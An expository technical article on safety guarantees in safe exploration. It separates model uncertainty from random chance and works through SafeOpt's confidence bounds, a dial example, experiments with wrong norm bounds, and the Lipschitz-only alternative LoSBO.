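# Model uncertainty and random chance in safe exploration guarantees

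## Two sources of probability in a safety guarantee

Safe exploration is learning by acting in an unknown environment while keeping to a safety constraint throughout. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the learner, or agent) improves its behaviour by trying actions and observing the results. Most reinforcement learning algorithms accept early mistakes in order to perform better later. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that such algorithms usually assume an ergodic environment, one in which the agent can get from any state to any other, so that every mistake can eventually be repaired. This assumption fails for a helicopter learning to fly, because after a crash it cannot return to any earlier state.

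Research on safe exploration therefore looks for guarantees, typically of the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never violates the constraint", where δ is a small number such as 0.05. This form does not specify the source of the probability. The learner may fail because it inferred the wrong model of the environment from its data, or it may fail by chance even with a perfect model. These two risks behave differently when the learner acts more than once, and a guarantee that covers one does not necessarily cover the other.

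### Bandits and Markov decision processes

In the bandit setting, the simpler of two common settings, the learner repeatedly chooses from the same actions and observes the result of each choice. Its actions do not affect later states. Safe Bayesian optimization, which works in this setting, searches for the best input to an unknown function, such as the best controller settings for a quadrotor, and tries only inputs it can already classify as safe. A fixed, unknown safety function gives each action or state a safety value, and the action or state is safe if that value meets a known threshold. Because the function is fixed, a safe action remains safe each time it is repeated.

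A Markov decision process (MDP) adds states to the bandit problem. Each action moves the system from its current state to a next one, and the model gives the probability of every possible next state. An episode is one run through the process, a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in that run, and a policy is the rule the learner uses to choose actions. A bandit learner can take any action in any round, but a learner in an MDP has to reach a state before it can act there, and it can get stuck on the way.

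Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended the bandit approach to MDPs and tested it on a simulated rover crossing real Martian terrain. The rover moves between squares one metre wide, and slopes steeper than 30 degrees may damage it. The safety function is the height of the current square minus the height of the next one, and the threshold, a cautious 25-degree slope, permits a climb of about 47 centimetres per step. Turchetta and colleagues assume deterministic transitions, so the command to go up always leads to the upper square, and all the uncertainty about safety comes from not knowing the heights beforehand.

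Now suppose the ground is loose, and one move in a hundred ends on a neighbouring square instead of the intended one. A perfect height map no longer keeps the rover safe, because the rover can slide into the crater even when the map shows exactly where it is.

### Ignorance and chance

The two sources are usually called epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty (engineers often write "aleatory"). Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in what happens next, and it remains even for someone who knows the model exactly. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure of both answers, but a dictionary would remove the uncertainty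 about the word. In reinforcement learning, Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2023), in *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Exploration*, locate epistemic uncertainty in the agent and aleatoric uncertainty in the environment.

Two imaginary machines show why the difference matters for safety. Machine A has a 1% chance of having a manufacturing defect that makes it fail every time it is used. Without the defect, it never fails. Machine B is a well-studied type that has a 1% chance of failing at each use, independently of the other uses.

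Each machine has a 1% chance of failing at the first use. The expected number of failures in 100 uses is also the same, at 0.01 × 100 = 1 for A and 100 × 0.01 = 1 for B. But the chance of at least one failure in those 100 uses stays at 1% for A, because whether it fails depends on a single unknown fact that is already settled. For B, each use is a separate draw, so the chance of no failures is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366 and the chance of at least one is 63.4%.

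If machine A is safe on its first use, it will be safe on every later use, so a learner can rule out this kind of risk with a single cautious test. Testing machine B does not lower its failure rate, and the risk at the next use is still 1% no matter how many safe uses came before.

The two cases differ mathematically in whether failures depend on one another. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on structural reliability, warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent, and that an analyst who misjudges the character of the uncertainty may overlook this. The uses of A are perfectly dependent, so if one fails, all fail. Treating them as independent would overstate the risk of at least one failure in 100 uses more than sixtyfold. The same mistake can also understate risk. Two independent machines of type B, one serving as backup for the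 other, fail together at a given use with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. Two machines of type A from one batch, which share the defect if there is one, fail together with probability 1%, so the backup does not reduce the risk.

### How the distinction depends on the model

The distinction between model uncertainty and random chance can blur. If a customer replaces machine A after each use with one from a new batch, and each batch has an independent 1% chance of the defect, the chance of at least one failure in 100 uses is 63.4%, the same as for B, although each machine still either has the defect or lacks it. Conversely, machine B might fail exactly when the room is too warm. An analyst without a thermometer would still assign a 1% chance of failure to each use, but one with a thermometer could discover what causes the failures.

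Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen build this into their definitions. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make a similar point about classification. Two classes may overlap when the data include only one feature of each object, so the uncertainty looks irreducible, but separate cleanly when a second feature is added. For the rover, a camera that distinguishes sand from rock could make some of the seemingly random slipping predictable.

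*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that two categories are too few for the quantities researchers want to describe. A common formula takes the total uncertainty of a prediction, measured as entropy, subtracts the average entropy that would remain if the model's parameters were known, and calls the difference epistemic. The formula works well for the two machines. Both have a total of about 0.08 bits at the first use, all of it epistemic for A and aleatoric for B. But the paper shows that in general, with finite data, the formula only estimates the reduction in uncertainty that further data would bring, and the estimate can be poor.

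Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, disputes the link between "epistemic" and "reducible" with a counterexample. A learner can take observations in two places. At the first, every observation is a fair coin flip that carries no information about the second, where the observation equals a hidden bit. The learner's uncertainty about the hidden bit is epistemic by the standard measure, yet no amount of data from the first place reduces it, while one observation at the second would remove it. Young concludes that reducibility is a property of the uncertainty together with the way of getting data.

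This objection matters more for safe exploration than for most of machine learning, because a cautious learner gathers data only where it already has reason to think acting is safe. It must then use those data to judge places it has not visited. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible without prior knowledge of the safety function, for example if the function is discontinuous. They therefore assume that similar states have similar safety values. Without this assumption, the rover could measure flat ground forever without learning whether the next square is a cliff.

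Disagreement over which uncertainties to call epistemic is less of a problem for guarantees than for general-purpose measures of uncertainty, because a theorem has to state its model, and the model specifies which quantities are random. Readers of a guarantee can set that disagreement aside and check which quantities are random and whether each takes one value for the whole run or a new value in each episode.

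### The candidates for randomness

Measurement noise is present in nearly every guarantee. The learner observes the safety value plus an error that changes with each measurement. An unlucky series of errors can make an unsafe action look safe, and the learner then acts on the wrong conclusion until better data correct it. Guarantees account for this with a confidence event, which holds if every confidence interval or set the learner uses contains the truth throughout the run. The confidence failure probability, δ, is the largest allowed probability that this event fails. Although each run has many measurement errors, the event holds or fails only once per run, so δ behaves like the defect in machine A. This assumes that the noise is in the sensor, as when a thermometer misreads a boiler's temperature. If the temperature itself fluctuates, a guarantee about its average does not limit individual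 peaks.

A prior over functions is a probability distribution over what the safety function might be, held before any data arrive. Under such a prior, the function is random, but it is drawn once and stays the same for the whole run. Turchetta and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which the values at nearby points are typically correlated, and describe its randomness as capturing their uncertainty about the environment. However, their safety theorem assumes one fixed function with a bound on its norm, a measure of its size and smoothness, so the probability 1 − δ comes from the noise alone. A 95% guarantee under a prior is an average over the functions that are plausible under it and may be poor for some of them, whereas a 95% guarantee for every fixed function within the bound holds for each of those functions separately.

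In a general MDP, transitions are random and are drawn anew at every step of every episode, as in the examples of the slipping rover and machine B. The trajectory risk of a policy is the probability, under the true transition probabilities, that one episode violates the safety constraint, and ε denotes the largest trajectory risk allowed. More data can help the learner estimate a policy's trajectory risk and choose a safer policy, but it cannot remove the risk from the policy it already has.

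The start state may also vary from episode to episode. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) include a distribution over start states in the probability they constrain, so the constraint holds on average over starts. An average risk of 1% could mean that one start in a hundred always leads to failure and the other ninety-nine are harmless. For predictions, Hüllermeier and Waegeman similarly distinguish coverage of at least 1 − δ on average over all cases from the same coverage in (almost) every case.

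Finally, the learner may randomize. Lu and Yi allow policies that choose actions randomly, and the violation probability then includes those choices. The timing matters here too. A random seed that fixes the policy once before deployment acts like the defect in A, while a new random draw at each action acts like the failures of B. The length of the experiment can also be random, as in Moldovan and Abbeel, where the time at which the operator recalls the system follows an exponential distribution.

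A guarantee also has to specify the period its probability covers. The theorem of Turchetta and colleagues covers the whole run jointly, but for their rover experiment, which allowed each algorithm up to 525 iterations, they chose narrower confidence intervals, aiming for safety per iteration. The two standards can differ greatly because a small risk per iteration can accumulate over a run, just as machine B's 1% risk per use becomes 63.4% over 100 uses.

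### One letter, several probabilities

These differences are hard to see because authors use the same letter for different probabilities. The last column of the table converts each symbol to a common notation, with δ for confidence failure and ε for trajectory risk.

| Work | Symbol | What it denotes | Cautious value | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel | δ | the "safety level": the smallest acceptable probability of being able to return home | near 1 | 1 − δ is an averaged failure probability |
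| Turchetta and colleagues | δ | the probability of visiting unsafe states | near 0 | δ |
| Lu and Yi | δ | the allowed probability that a trajectory's total cost exceeds its safety budget | near 0 | ε |
| Lu and Yi | ζ | the allowed probability that the guarantee itself fails | near 0 | δ |

Setting δ to 0.05 is strict in three rows of the table, but in the first row it would accept a 95% chance of never getting home. In the second row, Turchetta and colleagues can equate δ with the probability of visiting unsafe states only because their transitions are deterministic, so the rover stays safe whenever the confidence event holds. If the rover could slip, δ would still bound the probability that the confidence event fails, but not the probability of visiting an unsafe state. The meaning of ε also varies between papers. For Turchetta and colleagues it is the accuracy to which the learner must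 know the safety function, and for Lu and Yi it is a permitted loss of reward.

Lu and Yi need two symbols because they have two layers of probability to control. They prove that, with enough data and under their assumptions, the algorithm returns with probability at least 1 − ζ a policy whose violation probability is within the allowed limit. In translated symbols this is a nested guarantee, a statement of the form "with confidence at least 1 − δ, the trajectory risk is at most ε":

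P_data( P_trajectory(violation) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability concerns what happens in an episode under the chosen policy and the true transition probabilities. The outer one concerns the data from which the learner chose the policy. Structural engineers make the same distinction. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) consider a structure whose strength has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, under a load with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. If both are normally distributed and those four numbers are exact, the failure probability is 0.27%. The failure probability is also uncertain if the four numbers are estimates. Li and colleagues advise modelling the two sources of uncertainty separately, since mixing them can bias the analysis.

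Moldovan and Abbeel take a single average over the learner's belief about the transition probabilities and over the transitions themselves. The result is an averaged guarantee, with one failure probability that covers both ignorance and chance. For a single use of each machine, the averaged guarantee gives 1% for both A and B. The nested guarantee gives δ = 1% and ε = 0 for A, and δ = 0 and ε = 1% for B. From those pairs, an engineer can work out which of the two is likely to survive 100 uses.

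## Bandits: bounding an unknown safety function

In the bandit setting, the safety function is fixed and there are no random transitions, so a guarantee only has to account for the learner's uncertainty about the function. The best-known method is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. It was designed for tasks such as choosing electrical stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries, where some patterns are painful.

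### How SafeOpt decides what is safe

SafeOpt works with a finite set of actions. Each time the learner tries an action x, it observes y = f(x) + n, where f is the unknown function and n is noise. The action is safe if f(x) is at least the threshold h. In the original algorithm, f is also the reward to be maximized. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) allows several safety functions separate from the reward. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) does the same, and splits the run into a stage that expands the safe set and a stage that looks for the best action inside it.

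The user supplies an initial safe set S₀, because without one the learner would have no action it could try first. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that in robotics, a simulation or domain knowledge often yields settings that are safe but perform poorly.

To judge untried actions, the learner extrapolates from its readings with a Gaussian process. A kernel k(x, x′) specifies how strongly the values at x and x′ vary together. After t readings, the Gaussian process gives every action a mean and a variance:

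μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ y_t

σ_t²(x) = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ k_t(x)

Here y_t is the vector of readings, K_t is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of tried actions, k_t(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and each tried action, and λ is the assumed noise variance. The mean is a weighted sum of the readings, and the variance is smallest near actions the learner has tried often.

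The learner uses these to form a confidence interval for each action, μ_t(x) ± β_t σ_t(x). The multiplier β_t controls how cautious the learner is. (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues use β_t for the square of the multiplier, so β_t can mean different things in different papers.) The learner intersects each new interval with all earlier ones for the same action, and ℓ_t(x) is the lower end of the intersection.

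The learner compares this lower bound with the threshold. SafeOpt assumes a known Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast f can change, so that f cannot drop by more than L·d(x, x′) between two actions at distance d(x, x′). It admits an action x′ if some x in the previous safe set has a lower bound high enough to absorb the largest possible drop:

S_t = { x′ : ℓ_t(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x in S_{t−1} }

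Within S_t, the learner considers actions that might be the best and actions that might enlarge the safe set if their value were at the top of the interval. It tries the one with the widest interval. The safe set grows outwards from S₀, so the learner may never reach a good region that lies beyond an unsafe gap. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best action it can reach safely, which may be worse than the best safe action overall.

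A common variant drops the Lipschitz constant L and admits x′ whenever its own lower bound ℓ_t(x′) reaches h. Berkenkamp and colleagues used it on their quadrotor because a suitable L is hard to specify.

### The confidence lemma

SafeOpt's safety depends on its confidence intervals containing f. A confidence lemma gives a multiplier β_t large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals contain f at every action and after every reading. The lemma needs one assumption about the function and one about the noise.

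The lemma requires f to have a norm of at most B in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space of k, and the user has to supply B. This space contains the functions built by adding weighted copies of the kernel, each centred on some action, and the limits of such sums. The norm measures how much weight the construction needs, and it is large for functions that are tall or change abruptly. With the kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2), a function that equals 1 at both x = 0 and x = 0.5 can have a norm as low as 1.03, while one that falls from 1 to −1 between those points has a norm of at least 4.12.

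The noise must be R-sub-Gaussian, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Examples are normal noise with that standard deviation and zero-mean noise that never exceeds R in absolute value. The condition must hold given the full history, because the learner uses earlier noisy observations to choose its next action. An ordinary confidence interval for a sample of fixed size does not account for this dependence.

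Under these assumptions, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, obtain a usable multiplier from results in a 2012 doctoral thesis. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − μ_t(x)| ≤ β_t σ_t(x) for every action x and every t ≥ 1,

where β_t = B + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + K_t/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

The term B covers the error that the Gaussian process makes even without noise, because it pulls its estimates towards zero. The rest covers the noise. The logarithm of the determinant is twice the information that the readings carry about f, and it typically grows slowly, because later readings tend to repeat information from earlier ones.

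Other versions of the lemma give bounds of very different widths. The formula in the original SafeOpt paper assumes bounded noise and contains the factor 300 ln³(t/δ) under a square root. According to Fiedler and colleagues, analyses of SafeOpt-type algorithms most commonly use the bound B + R√(2(γ_t + 1 + ln(1/δ))), where γ_t is the most information that t readings could carry. This formula requires λ to be at least 1, which is easy to miss when copying it.

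### A worked example

Suppose a machine has one dial, the threshold is h = 0, and the user knows that setting 0 is safe. The candidate settings are 0.5 and 0.8. The learner uses the kernel above, with R = 0.2, λ = R² = 0.04, B = 1.5 and δ = 0.05. With this kernel, a function whose norm is at most 1.5 cannot have a slope steeper than 1.5, so L = 1.5.

The learner takes ten readings at setting 0, and they average 1.2. The mean there is 1.2 × 10/10.04 = 1.195, and the standard deviation is √(0.04/10.04) = 0.0631. Since all ten readings come from one action, the determinant is 1 + 10/0.04 = 251. The multiplier is

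β = 1.5 + √(ln 251 + 2 ln 20) = 1.5 + √11.52 = 4.89,

and the lower bound at setting 0 is 1.195 − 4.89 × 0.0631 = 0.886.

| Candidate | Largest possible drop from setting 0 | Guaranteed value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.886 − 0.75 = 0.136 | admit |
| 0.8 | 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.20 | 0.886 − 1.20 = −0.314 | do not admit yet |

Setting 0.8 may well be safe, but the learner cannot show it yet. If ten further readings at 0.5 averaged 0.9, the lower bound there would be 0.56. Setting 0.8 is 0.3 away from 0.5, so its lower bound would be 0.56 − 0.45 = 0.11, and the learner would admit it.

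This outcome depends on the choice of multiplier. With the original SafeOpt formula, the multiplier in this example would exceed 400, and the learner would not leave setting 0 in any realistic number of rounds. The formula that requires λ ≥ 1 would give about 2.3, less than half of the valid 4.89. Many implementations use 2, and when Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt that way 10,000 times on one test function, 2,862 runs violated the threshold.

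### Why safety follows, and why δ counts once

Suppose the confidence event holds, so that f(x) ≥ ℓ_t(x) for every action and at every time. Let x′ be any action that the learner admits on the strength of some x. Then

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ ℓ_t(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The first inequality follows from the Lipschitz assumption, the second from the confidence event and the third from the admission rule. The actions in S₀ are safe by assumption, so every action the learner can take is safe. For the variant without L, the proof is just f(x′) ≥ ℓ_t(x′) ≥ h.

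No probability appears in this chain. All of the chance is in whether the confidence event holds, and an unsafe action in any round implies that it has failed. Therefore

P(some action in the run is unsafe) ≤ P(the confidence event fails) ≤ δ.

With δ = 0.05, the unsafe outcomes of all 100 rounds lie inside one event of probability at most 5%, as with the defect in machine A. Multiplying δ by the number of rounds is therefore unnecessary, and would give a useless bound of 5.

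A longer run still has a cost, but the learner pays it in wider intervals. The accounting is easiest to see in Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, who assume that the reward function and the safety function are both draws from Gaussian processes. For N actions, the square of their multiplier in round t is

2 ln( 2N t² π² / (6δ) ).

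A normal variable lies more than c standard deviations from its mean with probability at most exp(−c²/2), so one interval in round t fails with probability at most 6δ/(2N π² t²). Summing over two functions and N actions gives a bound of 6δ/(π² t²) for the round. Since the sum of 1/t² over all rounds is π²/6, the failure probability for the whole run is at most δ. With 100 actions and δ = 0.05, the multiplier c is 4.2 in round 1, 6.0 in round 100 and 7.4 in round 10,000. The learner therefore needs somewhat stronger evidence to admit new actions in later rounds, but the probability of any failure during the run stays at or below 5%.

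A bound on the probability that any failure occurs does not limit how many occur. In the original SafeOpt, the lower bound for an action never decreases and the safe set never shrinks. If unlucky readings push an unsafe action's lower bound above its true value and the learner admits the action, later data cannot remove it from the safe set, and the learner may repeat it many times. The variant that Berkenkamp and colleagues ran on the quadrotor recomputes the intervals from all the data in each round, so it can withdraw an action when later readings correct the estimate.

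### What the probability ranges over

In the frequentist version of the lemma, f is fixed and only the noise is random. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that an adversary could choose f, as long as the norm of f stays within the bound. The adversary must choose f before the run, without seeing the noise.

The learner's uncertainty about f is epistemic, but the confidence level 1 − δ comes from chance in the data. With δ = 0.05, if one repeated the run many times with the same f and fresh noise, the confidence event would hold in at least 95% of the repetitions. This figure describes the procedure, not the probability that a particular run's intervals are right. For example, if two successive intervals for the same action do not overlap, the learner can be certain that the confidence event has failed, even though it followed a procedure with 95% confidence.

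Amani and colleagues' Bayesian guarantee averages over functions drawn from the prior as well as over noise. Unlike the frequentist version, it can give the probability that action x is safe given the particular readings observed, but this probability relies on the prior being right.

The two sets of assumptions are less interchangeable than many papers suggest. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues prove their theorem for functions with a bounded norm, but they test SafeOpt on functions drawn from a Gaussian process on a 50 × 50 grid, which they describe as a perfect match to their prior assumptions. The squared norm of such a function on the grid follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per grid point, so it averages 2,500 and the norm is about 50. A frequentist guarantee would then need B ≈ 50, and its intervals would extend at least 50 standard deviations on either side. The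 Bayesian formula covers these functions with a multiplier of about 5, because it only has to be right for most draws. The multiplier and the assumption about f in a guarantee should therefore come from the same theorem.

### All rounds together or each round separately

The guarantees so far cover all rounds jointly. Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, use a weaker, step-wise criterion:

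Pr( g(x_t) ≥ 0 ) ≥ α for every step t up to T,

where g is the safety function, drawn from a Gaussian process. Their motive is practical. In a test with 1,000 input dimensions, SafeOpt could not expand its safe set from the initial points at all.

In this notation, 1 − α is a failure probability per step. For α = 0.95 and 100 steps, the probability of at least one unsafe step ranges from 5%, if the same runs fail at every step, to 100%, if the failures fall in different runs. It is 99.4% if the steps are independent. The criterion does not determine which case applies. Guaranteeing 95% for all 100 steps together, without knowing how the failures depend on one another, requires dividing the 5% among the steps, which gives α = 0.9995 for each.

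The step-wise criterion allows much narrower intervals. For α = 0.95, the learner can admit any action whose posterior mean is at least 1.645 posterior standard deviations above the threshold, however many actions or rounds there are. The guarantee still holds when the learner picks the most attractive of many admitted actions, because under a correct prior each one is safe with probability at least 95% given the data, and the learner's choice depends only on the data. In the frequentist setting, the same choice would favour actions whose readings were high by chance, so the lemma there has to cover all actions at once.

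Wei and colleagues also allow α below 0.5. The learner then uses an upper confidence bound, and for α = 0.3 it may admit an action whose mean is half a standard deviation below the threshold. They add a bound on the expected total violation, the sum over all steps of how far g(x_t) falls below zero. For many kernels this bound grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average violation per step shrinks. This guarantee may suit a task where small violations do little harm, but not one where a single violation destroys the robot.

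As with the Martian rover, a joint guarantee can become a step-wise one in practice. Berkenkamp and colleagues thought the theoretical multiplier might be too conservative for experiments, so they used a constant of 2 on the quadrotor. They note that a constant roughly bounds the failure probability for each iteration rather than across all iterations together.

### Noise in the reading and noise in the outcome

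The safety proof shows that f(x) ≥ h. Whether this protects anyone depends on the source of the noise n, which the confidence lemma does not take into account.

Suppose the learner has certified an action whose true value f(x) is 0.2 above the threshold, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.2. If a poor sensor produces all of the noise, the real quantity is 0.2 above the threshold every time, and the action never causes harm. If the sensor is perfect and the quantity itself varies from one use to the next, the outcome falls below the threshold with probability

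P(0.2 + n < 0) = Φ(−1) = 15.9%,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Over 20 independent uses, the chance of at least one such outcome is 97%. More data would narrow the interval around 0.2 without changing this risk.

An engineer cannot separate the two sources from the readings alone. If the outcome varied with a standard deviation of 0.12 and the sensor added independent error with a standard deviation of 0.16, the readings would again have a standard deviation of 0.2, since 0.12² + 0.16² = 0.2². The true risk per use would then be 4.8%. The same data are compatible with risks of 0%, 4.8% and 15.9%, so the engineer needs separate knowledge of the sensor to choose between them.

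In published experiments, the noise is often variation in the outcome itself rather than measurement error. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues define f as an expected reward, so their theorem permits individual rewards below the threshold. Their film-recommendation test was stricter, since it judged each recommendation by the rating the user had given. SafeOpt only very rarely recommended a film rated below the threshold. In Berkenkamp and colleagues' quadrotor experiments, an overhead camera system measured positions accurately. They write that the noise term in their first experiment mostly represents differences in the vehicle's starting position, which change the flight itself. Their guarantee therefore concerns average performance over starting positions.

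How much this matters depends on the margin. In a later experiment, the quadrotor had to keep its peak angular velocity below 0.5 radians per second during a manoeuvre that is hard to fly with a peak below 0.4. The margin was therefore usually less than 0.1. Berkenkamp and colleagues modelled measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If this noise were real variation between flights, a controller with an average margin of 0.1 would exceed the limit in 15.9% of flights.

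Even sensor noise can cause harm. When Berkenkamp and colleagues constrained only tracking performance, the algorithm moved towards aggressive controller settings, and they ended the experiment after a serious crash. Such settings amplify measurement noise, which can cause crashes because the controller reacts to the noisy measurements in flight. This can happen even if the algorithm estimates tracking performance correctly. The safety function did not capture this danger, so the team added the limit on angular velocity.

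### Bounding the outcome itself

Related bandit methods also constrain something other than the individual outcome. Amani and colleagues describe their earlier work on safe linear bandits (2019) as a frequentist setting in which the constraint depends linearly on an unknown parameter. As in SafeOpt, an action is safe if a fixed function of the action and the parameter meets the limit. Conservative bandits, which Wu and colleagues formalized in 2016, start from a default strategy and constrain the cumulative reward. A bad round is acceptable if earlier rounds have built up enough reward to offset it, which suits a company testing web pages better than a patient receiving painful stimulation.

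The confidence lemma can still support a guarantee about outcomes, most simply if the learner raises the threshold. If the outcome is f(x) + n and n is normal with a known standard deviation s, the learner can require f(x) ≥ h + z·s, where z is the standard normal quantile for the risk it accepts. For a 1% risk z = 2.33, and with s = 0.2 the margin is 0.465. In the dial example, the learner could guarantee only 0.136 at setting 0.5, so it would no longer admit that setting. If the noise is only known to be sub-Gaussian, its probability of falling below −m is at most exp(−m²/(2R²)), and with R = 0.2 the margin for a 1% risk grows to 0.2 × √(2 ln 100) = 0.607. The result is a nested guarantee that, with confidence at least 1 − δ, every action the learner takes has a probability of at most ε of a harmful outcome, where ε now applies to a single use instead of an episode.

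Alternatively, the learner can record 1 if a trial ends safely and 0 if it does not, which doesn't require knowing the shape of the noise. The mean of this record is the probability of a safe outcome, which can serve as the safety function with a threshold of 1 − ε. Because each record is either 0 or 1, the noise is sub-Gaussian with R = 1/2, and the confidence lemma applies as long as the probability of a safe outcome varies smoothly enough with the action.

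The drawback is that this approach needs a lot of data. To show at 95% confidence that one action fails at most 1% of the time, a bound that uses only R = 1/2 needs about 15,000 trials, even if none of them fails. An exact binomial calculation needs 299. Measuring how close each trial came to failure gives far more information than recording whether it failed, but converting those measurements into a failure probability requires knowing how the outcomes vary.

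## When the assumptions behind the confidence level fail

The δ in a SafeOpt guarantee accounts only for the chance that noisy measurements mislead the algorithm, not for the chance that the guarantee's assumptions are false. The guarantee holds only if the kernel suits the safety function, the function's norm is at most B, the noise is no larger than the user stated and, where the algorithm uses a Lipschitz constant L, that constant is large enough.

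If an engineer gives probability p to all the assumptions being true, the run is safe with probability at least p(1 − δ). With p = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 89.1%. Reducing δ to 0.0001 raises the bound only to 89.99%, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the chance that an assumption is false.

In the dial example, with B = 1.5 and L = 1.5, the learner admitted setting 0.8 after its readings averaged 1.2 at setting 0 and 0.9 at setting 0.5. A function with a norm of 1.25 passes through those two values, so the readings are consistent with the bound. But so does a function with a norm of 5.0 that falls to −0.1 at setting 0.8. If that were the true function, the learner would still admit 0.8, which would be unsafe. If the user had supplied B = 5 and L = 5, the lower bound at setting 0 would have been 0.67 after the first ten readings, and the learner could have moved only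 0.13 along the dial.

### Experiments with a wrong norm bound

Fiedler and colleagues tested the effect of a norm bound that is too small, using a function with a known norm of 10. They ran SafeOpt on it 10,000 times with fresh noise and δ = 0.01. With the true norm in the formula for the multiplier, no run was unsafe. With a norm bound of 2.5, 1,338 runs (13.4%) were unsafe, compared with the guaranteed maximum of 1%.

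They also ran each version 10,000 times on each of 100 random functions with norm 10. In the table, performance is the value of the learner's best guess, as a percentage of the distance from the threshold to the function's maximum.

| Setting | Runs that could not start | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant multiplier of 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
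| B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

The 13.38% for the worst function matches the 1,338 unsafe runs, so the single-function experiment appears to show the worst of the 100 cases. With B = 2.5, an average of 0.859% of runs were unsafe, which is within the guaranteed limit of 1%. The guarantee still fails, because it has to hold for each function separately.

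Setting B very high is safe but can prevent the learner from exploring at all. When B was twice the true norm, more than two-thirds of the runs never started, and 30% never started even when B equaled the true norm.

Another experiment shows why success on a few functions is weak evidence for a constant multiplier. For each of 100 functions, Fiedler and colleagues generated 10,000 random data sets and checked whether intervals with a multiplier of 2 contained the whole function. On average, the intervals failed to do so for 2,727 of a function's 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions. A spread that large means the intervals nearly always worked for some functions and usually failed for others.

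The kernel can also be wrong. A norm bound applies only to a particular kernel, and a function can have a small norm under one length scale (the kernel's setting for the distance over which values change) and a large or infinite norm under another. When Fiedler and colleagues made the learner's length scale four times too long, some runs were unsafe even though they had supplied the function's norm under the original kernel. The number of unsafe runs is unclear because they report 12.57% of all runs but only 9.43% (943 in 10,000) for the worst function, whose rate cannot be below the average. Using a kernel from a different family with the correct length scale made little difference to performance.

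### Why a valid norm bound is hard to obtain

Mathematicians have several exact formulas for the norm, but Fiedler and colleagues argue that none gives an engineer a usable upper bound. Some formulas compute the norm from the function's values on ever finer grids. They require exact values, but the learner has only noisy ones, and a finite grid gives only a lower bound. For many common kernels, the norm can also be written as an integral over the function's frequencies that weights rapid oscillations heavily. This formula helps explain what a large norm means, but an engineer would need to know the unknown function's frequency content to calculate it.

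Fiedler and colleagues know of no non-trivial case in which anyone has derived a numerical upper bound on the norm from realistic prior knowledge. They suggest that the problem has received little attention because many other kernel methods do not need such a bound. The theory behind those methods requires only that the norm be finite, whereas SafeOpt uses the bound B to decide what to try. Users also cannot tune B by trial and error, because a trial with too small a value may cause harm.

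*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) applies the argument to controller tuning, where each trial runs on a physical machine. It concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on a numerical norm bound.

### Using only a slope and a noise bound

The alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose is LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization), which does not use the norm to decide what is safe. The user supplies the Lipschitz constant L and a bound E on the size of the noise. After a reading y at action x, the learner admits every action x′ for which

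y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The proof is the same as SafeOpt's, except that it uses y − E as the lower bound on f(x), which is valid because the noise is at most E. If L and E are valid, every action is certain to be safe, so the guarantee has no δ. The algorithm still uses a Gaussian process to choose which safe action to try next, but a bad kernel or multiplier can only make the search less efficient.

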